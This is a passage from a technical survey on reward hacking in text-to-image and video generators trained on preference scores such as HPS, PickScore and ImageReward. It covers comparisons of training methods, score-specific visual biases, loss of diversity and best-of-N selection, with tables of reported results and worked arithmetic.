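r(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + cos(100x), which varies from 0 to 2. A method that follows the slope at one point may react to the ripple as much as to the trend. If the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 around a mean μ, the ripple almost disappears, and the slope of the average score becomes 1 + 0.011 cos(100μ).

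However, the smoothing comes from the noise, not from hiding the gradient. For any smooth score,

d/dμ average of r(x) = average of r′(x) = average of r(x)(x − μ)/σ²

Backpropagation estimates the middle expression when the sampler is noisy, and a policy gradient estimates the last. Tighkhorshid and colleagues make the same point about full denoising chains. The two methods therefore estimate the same quantity, unless backpropagation uses a deterministic sampler or stops after a few steps, as DRaFT usually does.

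The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained each method on ImageReward until it converged. For the results in the table, the reward did not include the aesthetic score. People ranked the results on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison.

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
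| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

Reward-weighted training is ordinary training on the base model's own pictures, with high-scoring ones counting more. A fifth method, RAFT, diverged and came last.

ReFL raised ImageReward by two thirds more than the policy gradient did, so it may rank poorly only because it optimized the score further. DRaFT is a fairer comparison because it reached nearly the same reward as the policy gradient. DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the base model's, while the policy gradient's rose, and people preferred the policy gradient's pictures.

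But the policy-gradient run also kept training on 12 million real pictures that the aesthetic predictor had rated highly, which could explain its higher aesthetic score and some of its appeal to people. DRaFT's objective has no term for training on real pictures. ReFL's objective does, and ReFL's aesthetic score rose slightly even though it reached the highest reward of all. The extra pictures therefore explain the aesthetic scores at least as well as access to the gradient does.

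*ReDiF* has a more controlled comparison of policy gradients and backpropagation, but on a different task. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained a fast generator to reproduce the pictures of a slow one, using similarity in the features of one or more encoders as the reward. Both methods had the same reward, starting model and training budget. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CLIP as the only encoder, FID was 27.42 for the policy gradient and 31.82 for backpropagation. The untrained fast generator had an FID of 31.45, so backpropagation barely changed the score, which looks more like slow learning than reward hacking. *ReDiF* doesn't compare the methods at equal reward, and it notes that the backpropagation runs also used a deterministic sampler and a truncated gradient.

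Policy gradients don't prevent reward hacking. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues extended a policy-gradient run from 20 epochs to 50, the pictures had structured artifacts by epoch 35. *TMPO* (2026) attributes reward hacking to maximizing reward, which favours a few high-scoring kinds of picture over the full range of good ones. ReFL and DRaFT also maximize reward.

The claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Backpropagation can reach a high score in far fewer updates than a policy gradient, so hacking may well appear earlier in training. But none of these experiments cleanly shows whether backpropagation produces worse images at the same score.

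### Which denoising steps cause the trouble

Work from 2026 compares only policy-based methods at equal reward. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the metric gaming to training on the last denoising steps. By then the picture's structure is settled, so further optimization mostly adjusts fine details to suit the scorer. In the earliest steps, the picture is mostly noise, and its final score is weak evidence of whether a step was good.

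Their method, AdaScope, trains only on the steps in between. It starts once the predicted picture's CLIP similarity to the prompt changes steadily from step to step, and stops once the gain in reward levels off. On average, it trained on steps 5 to 32. They added it to four existing methods and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 until the aesthetic score reached 7.

| Method | Hours: all steps | Hours: AdaScope | ImageReward: all steps | ImageReward: AdaScope | PickScore: all steps | PickScore: AdaScope |
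|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 5.16 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 6.98 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 13.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| TDPO | 9.45 | 4.37 | −0.47 | 0.07 | 21.3 | 21.6 |

DPOK adds a KL penalty to a policy gradient, D3PO learns from preferences between pictures, and TDPO gives rewards at individual denoising steps. AdaScope saved time with every method. It improved held-out scores a lot for TDPO and slightly for DDPO, but made them worse for D3PO. AdaScope skips both early and late steps, so these results can't show that the late steps cause hacking.

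Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, blame the practice of giving every step the same final reward. Their method, SGPO, divides denoising into three stages with different rewards:

- Early steps earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
- Middle steps earn the preference score, plus a term that encourages exploration.
- Late steps earn a reward for staying close to the picture that the base model would have made.

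In a comparison that included DDPO and SGPO, each method was trained until its aesthetic score was about 6. DDPO's PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 all fell below the base model's. SGPO's ImageReward rose from 0.916 to 0.998 and its PickScore from 21.29 to 21.56, while its HPSv2 fell from 0.280 to 0.278. SGPO's FID was 49.36, much lower than DDPO's 95.15. The comparison gives no FID for the base model, presumably because its images were the reference set for FID. If so, SGPO's late-stage reward directly favours a low FID.

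Another experiment suggests that the exploration term matters more than the stages. With PickScore as the reward, ordinary training gave an aesthetic score of 5.310. Adding an exploration reward at every step raised this to 5.674, the middle-stage reward alone gave 5.732, and all three stages together gave 5.808.

*PAST* (2026) ends denoising early during training, once the picture looks clean and matches the prompt. All three papers have the same two lead researchers, so the late-step explanation still needs an independent test.

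If it is right, it suggests another reason backpropagation might cause more hacking. DRaFT-1 takes its gradient only from the final step, and ReFL takes its gradient from a step near the end, which is where Yan and colleagues would stop training. Clark and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 50, but they compared the reward each one reached, not image quality at the same reward.

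## What images look like after training on preference scores

Training on a preference model usually changes the look of nearly every picture, and the change depends on the score. Training on HPS produces strong colours, PickScore leads to smooth and simple images, and scores that measure only how well an image matches the prompt lead to scenes with nothing but the requested objects. Malformed hands and bent rackets appear with all of these scores.

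### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared three rewards by training Janus-Pro, a generator that builds pictures token by token, on each one separately. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector. All the runs used the same prompts, and the researchers tracked eight scores over about 3,000 steps.

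| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical look |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector, alignment judge | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Detector | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA (image quality) | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Alignment judge | Alignment judge | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |

The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward (a general-purpose judge) did not rise consistently under any reward. The PickScore result is the most informative, because PickScore and HPS are so similar that images people really liked more should have scored higher on both.

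The HPS run's scores also began to collapse early, soon after 1,200 steps, so the researchers plotted the run only up to that point.

### Malformed objects

All four runs produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented these defects, Hong and colleagues used the 202 pairs of intact and defective images described earlier. The table gives the full results, where a tie counts as half correct in the accuracy figures.

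| Score | Intact image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Alignment judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

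The metrics that scored near 0.5 failed in different ways. The detector and the alignment judge mostly tied, but when they didn't, they were right about three times in four. HPS and DeQA never tied, and did little better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA fell below the 87 to 115 correct answers that guessing would usually give, so they tended to score the defective images higher on these pairs. A generator trained on the aesthetic predictor might therefore lose reward for straightening a bent racket.

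ImageReward did best of the existing scores, but Hong and colleagues did not train on it, so we don't know whether training on it would have led to fewer malformed objects.

The paper treats these defects as a universal form of reward hacking, but its evidence that training fails to remove them is stronger than its evidence that training causes them. ArtifactReward, a score the researchers built to detect such defects, didn't improve meaningfully under any of the four rewards. On the EvalAlign benchmark, the score for how faithful images are to reality fell slightly after HPS training, from 0.764 to 0.757, and rose slightly after training on ArtifactReward.

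### Did HPS make the pictures more realistic?

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the diagnosis. On WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, GPT-4o rates each image's consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. HPS training raised the realism score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.355 to 0.4515 but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version.

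| Reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3550 | 0.5470 | 0.2420 | 0.4340 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 | 0.2960 | 0.4160 |
| Detector | 0.4100 | 0.5170 | 0.2905 | 0.4445 |
| Alignment judge | 0.4750 | 0.5800 | 0.3210 | 0.4420 |
| HPS and detector | 0.4805 | 0.5697 | 0.3185 | 0.4780 |

GPT-4o may to some extent mistake vivid, polished pictures for realistic ones, but this alone would not explain why it marked the larger HPS-trained model down. LMM4LMM, a benchmark with different judges, shows the same split between the two models. Its perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, rose from 0.406 to 0.424 for the small model and fell from 0.439 to 0.436 for the large one.

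The stage of training probably matters too. A collapsed model would be unlikely to improve on all three WISE ratings, so the small model's results presumably come from before the collapse, when images can still improve as the reward rises.

The effect of HPS training on a model's realism may depend most on how realistic its images were beforehand. After training, the two models have almost the same realism, which is an improvement for the weak one and a loss for the strong one. Two models can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense if HPS pulls any generator towards a particular look, which can be more realistic than a weak generator's images and less realistic than a strong one's.

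The claim of hacking is well supported for the larger model, which got worse than its base model in both realism and consistency. It is doubtful for the smaller model. The detector and alignment judge scored its pictures lower after HPS training, but GPT-4o rated them more consistent with their prompts. The evaluations used different prompts, and all the graders were models. A blind human comparison with the base model would be a better test.

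### The look that each score favours

In 2023, Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore, with the same 45 animal prompts and random seeds for comparison. Training on HPSv2 produced more colourful and less photographic pictures, and the style carried over to subjects other than animals.

A larger run on all three scores made pictures more detailed, even when the prompt asked for a simple style. It also improved accuracy on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the trained model almost always drew correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time.

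*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a colour bias for each preference model: reddish tones for HPSv2, purple for PickScore and overexposed areas for ImageReward. It presents these as known tendencies and doesn't measure them. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generators trained on the aesthetic predictor's scores come to produce images with similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

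In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. They generated 16 candidates for each prompt and used a score to pick the best and worst. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs picked by HPSv2 led to bright, busy and vividly coloured images, while pairs picked by PickScore led to dim, simple and muted ones.

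The table gives GPT-4's ratings of the results on one of their two benchmarks, BrushBench.

| Inpainting model | Before training | Trained with HPSv2 | Trained with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | 79.4 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

The paper's explanation is that BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so PickScore's restraint suits them, while FLUX.1 Fill's are plain and benefit from HPSv2. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill are small, but the second benchmark ranks the two scores the same way for both models. HPSv2 didn't make either model worse here, unlike in the Janus-Pro study, but both studies suggest that a score's effect depends on the generator being trained.

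As more training data selected using HPSv2 was added, scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. A developer who saw only the first four scores would have concluded that more data was better.

### What people thought of HPS-trained pictures

Shen, Li and colleagues trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, and also had five annotators rate the pictures for each of 500 prompts. The last two columns show how often the annotators chose the top rating, "excellent".

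| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3% | 3.7% |

All three methods raised all three preference scores, including the two not used in training, but lowered the share of pictures that people rated excellent overall. DanceGRPO's pictures often had glossy surfaces and bright outlines around objects. Its aesthetic score, which was also held out of training, rose from 5.87 to 6.02 and so didn't reflect the decline in people's ratings either.

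These percentages cover only the top rating, and the study's main purpose was to promote the researchers' own method. Still, the result is more direct evidence of reward hacking than anything in the Janus-Pro study, because people judged the pictures.

HPSv2.1 could itself detect some of the loss of realism. Shen, Li and colleagues used it to score each picture twice, first with "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and then with "CG Render", and subtracted the second score from the first. The difference fell from 0.463 to 0.414 after DanceGRPO training, which suggests a drift from photographs towards computer graphics. But it rose to 0.470 after ReFL training, although people saw less realism in those pictures too, so this check is unreliable.

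A separate test with PickScore compared training on only the noisiest quarter of the denoising process, only the final, least noisy quarter, and the whole process. Annotators found many more images that were too saturated, too smooth or short of detail after training on the final quarter. This supports another research group's late-step explanation of reward hacking, though the test used a different training method.

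### Where these tastes come from

A preference model learns from whatever distinguishes the chosen images from the rejected ones. Shen, Li and colleagues point out that the usual training sets contain pictures from outdated generators. If the better pictures from those generators tended to be more colourful, a network could learn to reward colour. "Painting" is the most frequent word in the prompts of HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, which may help explain why training on HPSv2 scores makes photographs look more like paintings. None of these papers traces the red or purple tint to particular images, so these explanations are plausible guesses.

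Raters also often disagree. Shen, Li and colleagues cite agreement of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPDv2. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that when training reduces complicated preferences to one number, it preserves easily measured surface traits, such as high-contrast image artifacts.

Even a mild, genuine preference can become extreme under optimization. Suppose raters compare pictures whose saturation differs by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and choose the more saturated one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the network's score keeps rising at that rate, increasing saturation by 0.5 adds about 2.0, which predicts that 88% of people would prefer the result. But the raters never compared pictures that far apart in saturation, and many would find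 the more saturated one garish.

A second piece of arithmetic explains why the same tint can appear whatever the prompt asks for. Models like HPSv2 and PickScore multiply an image vector f(x) by a text vector g(p). If ḡ is the average text vector over all prompts, then

f(x) · g(p) = f(x) · ḡ + f(x) · ( g(p) − ḡ )

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt, so a generator can learn one colour change that raises it and earn a higher reward on every prompt. This is consistent with Shen, Li and colleagues' view that the bias comes mainly from the image side of the model.

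Preferences about people can enter a score in the same way. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored edited portraits with five preference models and compared them with CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 gave attractive faces higher scores, while CLIP and the aesthetic predictor showed different patterns. Several of the preference models started as CLIP, so the bias probably comes from their later training on human choices. But the aesthetic predictor was also trained on human ratings, so such training doesn't always produce this bias.

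Tests that use edited images can mislead, however. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) found an apparent preference for darker skin in altered synthetic faces, but the effect disappeared on 210 real faces. The scorer gave the real faces lower scores whether their skin was lightened or darkened, so it was responding to the editing rather than to skin tone.

Biases in preference scores matter more once a generator trains on those scores. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimizing for them disproportionately sexualizes women in images and reinforces gender and racial stereotypes.

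### Video: better frames, less motion

Developers also train video generators on image scores, with each frame scored separately. If the reward is the average score of the frames, a generator can maximize it by repeating its highest-scoring frame. Motion itself adds nothing to the reward, and can lower it by blurring a frame or moving the subject out of a good pose.

In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took a fast video generator that had learned plausible motion but little texture and trained it further on ImageReward. When they scored randomly chosen frames during training, the amount of motion fell by more than 10 percentage points. Scoring only the last frame preserved more of it.

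With the last-frame reward, the generator's total score on VBench, a collection of video tests, rose from 68.8 to 84.9, slightly above the 84.3 of the model from which the researchers had derived it. VBench measures motion, but it also rewards a consistent subject, a steady background and a lack of flicker, and a nearly frozen video can do well on those three. The total score could therefore hide some of the loss of motion.

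Some developers add a separate reward for motion. *Stream4D* (2026) uses HPSv2 to score the look of each frame and adds a second term that is highest at moderate movement, so still or wildly moving videos receive less reward.

People can favour stillness even when they judge whole videos. In *DenseDPO* (2025), ordinary DPO on human comparisons of videos improved everything except the amount of motion, and some of the resulting videos were almost static. The paper attributes this to a bias in the preference data.

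Whole-video scores can also miss other faults. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator HunyuanVideo on an existing motion-quality score, which rose from −0.10 to 0.16, but the videos still contained deformed bodies and impossible physics. Training on a new reward, learned from pass-or-fail labels for those faults, visibly reduced them and raised the motion-quality score further, to 0.33, although that score was no longer the target.

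## Loss of diversity

An image generator trained to maximize a quality score can make nearly the same picture every time, even if each one looks excellent. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because the scores are flawed or because training maximizes an average score.

### Why maximizing an average leads to repetition

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that maximizing the average is enough to cause it. Suppose that, for a given prompt, a generator draws picture x with probability p(x), and the picture's score is r(x). Training tries to raise the average score

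J = Σ p(x) r(x)

Let M be the highest score that any picture gets. The probabilities add up to 1, so

M − J = Σ p(x) ( M − r(x) )

No term on the right is negative, so J reaches M only if the generator never produces a picture that scores below M. If a single picture has the top score, the optimal generator produces only that picture.

A generator gets the highest average score by always drawing the top-scoring image, however small that image's lead. Suppose four attractive pictures of a fox score 0.90, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.88. A generator that draws all four equally often averages 0.89, while one that always draws the first averages 0.90. The repetitive generator would still score higher even if the scores matched people's average ratings exactly. This doesn't depend on how the generator was trained.

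The theoretical argument that variety collapses assumes an ideal generator that can produce any distribution of pictures. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and often changes only a small add-on such as LoRA, but Jena and colleagues report that variety still collapses. They trained Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore with DRaFT, the backpropagation method of Clark and colleagues, and asked for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The base model's pictures varied in pose and background, but the trained model's pictures, made from the same starting noise, had lost this variation.

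### Is the score at fault?

Clark and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards", a view that Jena and colleagues quote and reject. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, the pictures improved at first but eventually converged on very similar, high-scoring images.

The aesthetic predictor used to score this run ignores the prompt, an obvious deficiency that allows the same picture to score highest for all 45 prompts. A score that also checked for the requested animal would discourage the generator from drawing one picture for every prompt. But the generator could still draw the same cat whenever someone asked for a cat, which is the repetition expected from the mathematical argument.

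That argument weakens when pictures tie for the top score, because any mix of the tied pictures is then optimal, even a very varied one. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that the score isn't flat at its maximum. That assumption is reasonable for preference models, whose scores rarely tie exactly, but it doesn't hold for the counting reward used with Flow-GRPO. This reward gives 1 to every picture with the right number of objects, so a model can maximize it with or without losing diversity. If every picture in a group gets 1, all their advantages are zero, and training doesn't favour any of them.

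The proof also covers only scores that judge each picture separately, unlike FID. To see how a term for variety changes the optimum, take two pictures that score 0.9 and 0.8, and let p be the share of the first. Two random draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If each point of that probability earns a bonus λ, the objective is

J = 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) + λ · 2p(1 − p)

With λ = 0.1, the best generator draws the first picture 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time. With λ = 0.05 or less, it draws only the first, so a weak bonus doesn't prevent collapse.

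The two views are largely compatible. Jena and colleagues are right that a more accurate score for single pictures wouldn't remove the pressure to repeat the best one. But if users want variety, any score that rates pictures one at a time is deficient, however accurate. Both papers call the collapse reward hacking. Under the formal definition in *GARDO*, hacking is impossible when the score equals the true reward, so the term fits only if the true reward includes variety.

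### Attempts to reward variety

Clark and colleagues first tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the scorer during training. The pictures still converged, even at a dropout rate of 0.95. Jena and colleagues explain why. If u stands for the random choice of which parts to switch off, training on average maximizes

r̃(x) = average over u of r_u(x)

This is another fixed score with its own highest-scoring image. The failure supports their argument but doesn't count against Clark and colleagues' view, because randomly weakening a deficient score leaves it deficient.

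Clark and colleagues also added a reward for differences between pictures in the same training batch. When this reward had a large weight, the pictures became more varied, but their aesthetic score fell and some looked overly stylized.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, had more success with a bonus for variety among pictures of the same prompt. They measure the distance between pictures with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. Picture i in a group of G earns

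d_i = 1/(G − 1) · Σ_j ‖ E(x_i) − E(x_j) ‖²

where E(x) is the DreamSim vector of picture x and the sum runs over the other pictures. They cap the bonus, because broken pictures can also be very different from the rest. Their full method, DRIFT, also adds noise to the prompt's encoding and trains on a subset of similar pictures from each group.

The test used 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore. The reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the average squared distance between pictures generated from the same prompt.

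| Model | Reward | Distance in DreamSim | Distance in CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.647 | 0.213 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.097 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.109 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.124 |

DRIFT reached a higher reward than GRPO and kept more variety, so it didn't preserve variety just by training less. But its pictures were still much more alike than the base model's. It avoided only about a third of GRPO's loss in DreamSim distance, which was part of DRIFT's reward, and less than a quarter of the loss in CLIP distance.

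One reason may be that reinforcement learning trains only on pictures the generator currently makes. Liu, Li and colleagues point out that once the generator stops producing a certain kind of picture, training receives no signal about it. For example, if the generator no longer draws night scenes, a bonus for variety can't reward them.

The paper also presents a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal generators unchanged. If that were true, collapse would remain optimal. But this type of proof requires the bonus to be zero at the end of the process, and here finished pictures receive the bonus. The bonus can therefore change the optimum, as in the example with two pictures, and a remedy for collapse needs to change it.

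### Preference mode collapse

In December 2025, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a name. They define preference mode collapse as a form of reward hacking in which a generator converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, for example with one style or constant overexposure. They also built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

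- **Identity:** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of faces. Lower is better.
- **Style:** The prompts name 27 art styles, such as Rococo. For each generated picture, the program finds the most similar painting in a large collection of real ones and counts how many different paintings come up. It estimates what this count would be with unlimited pictures, then divides by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
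- **Layout:** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats on a white background. A detector draws a box around each object. The program compares pictures of the same prompt and subtracts the average overlap of their boxes from 1.
- **Tone:** The prompts ask for properties such as muted colours or dim light. The measure, called the photographic variance score, adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

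Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, then repeated both runs with CLIP similarity added to the reward. The last column of the table shows the Flow-GRPO run with CLIP similarity.

| Measure | FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Identity similarity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
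| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tone variety | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.316 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 | 1.744 |

After Flow-GRPO training on HPS alone, style coverage fell by 75% and tone variety by 59%. ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose slightly, so a developer who checked only HPS and ImageReward would have seen both scores improve.

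GenEval fell from 0.663 to 0.517, so the generator also became worse at drawing the requested objects, colours and positions. A score that rated single pictures perfectly would have penalized that, so the collapse in this experiment can't be entirely the kind that Jena and colleagues predict for such a score. HPS evidently gave too little weight to the prompt.

Adding CLIP similarity to the reward seems to confirm this, because GenEval and identity variety returned almost to their original levels. But layout variety also recovered by about two thirds, although CLIP similarity doesn't reward different arrangements for the same prompt. HPS rose less in this run, so weaker optimization of HPS may explain part of the recovery.

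People also noticed the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators 80 sets of pictures, each with results from five models, and asked which model best produced the requested variety without repetition. For tone, the evaluators chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the base model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, D2-Align, which corrects a bias in the score and ranked first on all four of their measures. They designed the prompts and measures and trained the competing models themselves, so this result needs independent testing. The collapse itself is better supported. Liu, Li and colleagues found a large loss of variety with other generators and measures, and the Flow-GRPO paper had already reported that pictures converged on a single style after training on PickScore.

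### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

A generator can draw the same wooden table every time someone asks for "a table", yet produce a glass or metal one on request. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, measure these abilities separately. They start with vague prompts such as "A table in a living room" and add details to make specific ones, such as "A metal table in a living room". VQAScore then estimates how strongly each picture shows each possible material. For attribute a, such as "metal", they compute

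S(a) = average score of a − average score of the other attributes of that type

The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S on vague prompts, so it is high when no attribute dominates. The Can-It score is the average S for the requested attribute on specific prompts.

If the pictures for "a table" score 0.9 for wood and 0.1 each for metal and glass, S is 0.8 for wood and −0.4 for the other two. The average absolute value of S is 0.53, which gives a Does-It score of 0.47. If prompts for a metal table produced the same pictures, S for metal would still be −0.4, and the Can-It score would show that the generator had not followed the prompt.

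The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Teotia and colleagues raised the strength of classifier-free guidance from 2 to 7.5 in one generator, its Can-It score rose from 0.261 to 0.315, while its Does-It score fell from 0.839 to 0.802. With stronger guidance, the generator followed specific requests better but produced less variety when the prompt left details open. They didn't test training on preference scores, which can damage both abilities at once.

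| Measure | What it compares | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim distance, layout variety | Pictures of the same prompt | Repetition when the prompt leaves details open |
| Does-It | Attributes in pictures of a vague prompt | A default that dominates, such as wooden tables |
| Identity, style and tone in DivGenBench | Pictures of many different prompts, pooled | Pictures that stay alike when the requests differ |
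| Can-It, GenEval | Each picture with its own prompt | Failure to draw what the prompt asks for |

The measures of identity, style and tone don't depend on whether each picture fits its own prompt. If a generator always drew Rococo paintings for Cubism prompts and vice versa, its style coverage wouldn't change. Tone variety can also rise when a picture is bright for a "dim" prompt or dim for a "bright" one. High scores therefore don't prove that a generator follows instructions, though a sharp fall is good evidence that it has stopped responding to some of them.

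Comparisons with the base model raise another problem. Recall, for example, falls if training changes every picture from a photograph to a painting, even if poses and backgrounds remain as varied as before. Jena and colleagues propose comparing only how widely the pictures spread:

distance = Σ ( λ_i − λ′_i )²

Here λ_i and λ′_i are the variances of the base and trained models' Inception features along their main directions, sorted by size. A uniform shift in style doesn't change these variances, so it adds nothing to the distance. But the distance doesn't depend on what varies, so a generator that replaced varied poses with equally varied wallpaper could still score well.

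### When users may want less variety

Some of the variety in a base model's pictures consists of mistakes. Clark and colleagues' model learned to draw "a raccoon washing dishes" reliably. Pictures from such a model may resemble each other more than the base model's do, but few users would miss the failures.

Developers sometimes narrow the output on purpose. Clark and colleagues trained a generator using a classifier that detects unsafe images. For the prompt "swimsuit", the base model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits, while the trained model drew swimsuits laid flat. This change could lower the score on a measure of variety, even though the developers wanted it.

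How much the loss of diversity matters also depends on what the pictures are for. Someone who needs a single illustration may be happy with the highest-scoring one every time, and an illustrator may want a character to look the same throughout a book. But someone who asks for four poster drafts has little use for four near-copies, and a developer generating training data for another model usually needs a wide range of examples. Liu, Li and colleagues accordingly say that DRIFT is mainly for tasks with many valid outputs. None of these users benefits when a request for a dim, muted picture produces the same bright one as every other prompt.

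## Choosing samples, checkpoints and training data by score

A developer can game a score by starting with more candidates than needed and keeping the ones that score best, without steering or training a model toward the score. The candidates may be images, trained models, sampler settings or training photographs. Their high scores usually reflect both better quality and luck, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

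### Best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling, a program generates N images for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Suppose each score S is the image's true quality Q plus an error E, and that Q and E are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. Measured from the average image, the winner then has

average quality = a_N σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

average error = a_N σ_E² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²)

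Here a_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 2.34 for N = 64. If both standard deviations are 1, the winner's averages are:

| | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.46 | 3.31 |
| Quality | 0.73 | 1.66 |
| Error | 0.73 | 1.66 |

The winner's expected error and quality both more than double. Selection still improves quality here, although 16 times as many images bring only 2.3 times the gain. Reporting the scores used to pick the winners would be a mistake, because they overstate the improvement by a factor of two. A second scorer with unrelated errors would give the right figure.

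Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose that one image in 50 has a feature that adds 10 points to its score but has nothing to do with quality. A group of 4 has an 8% chance of containing such an image, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. When one is present, it nearly always wins, so the search is choosing among the one or two images with the feature instead of all 64. From groups of 4 to groups of 64, the winner's average score rises from 2.1 to 8.5, while its average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

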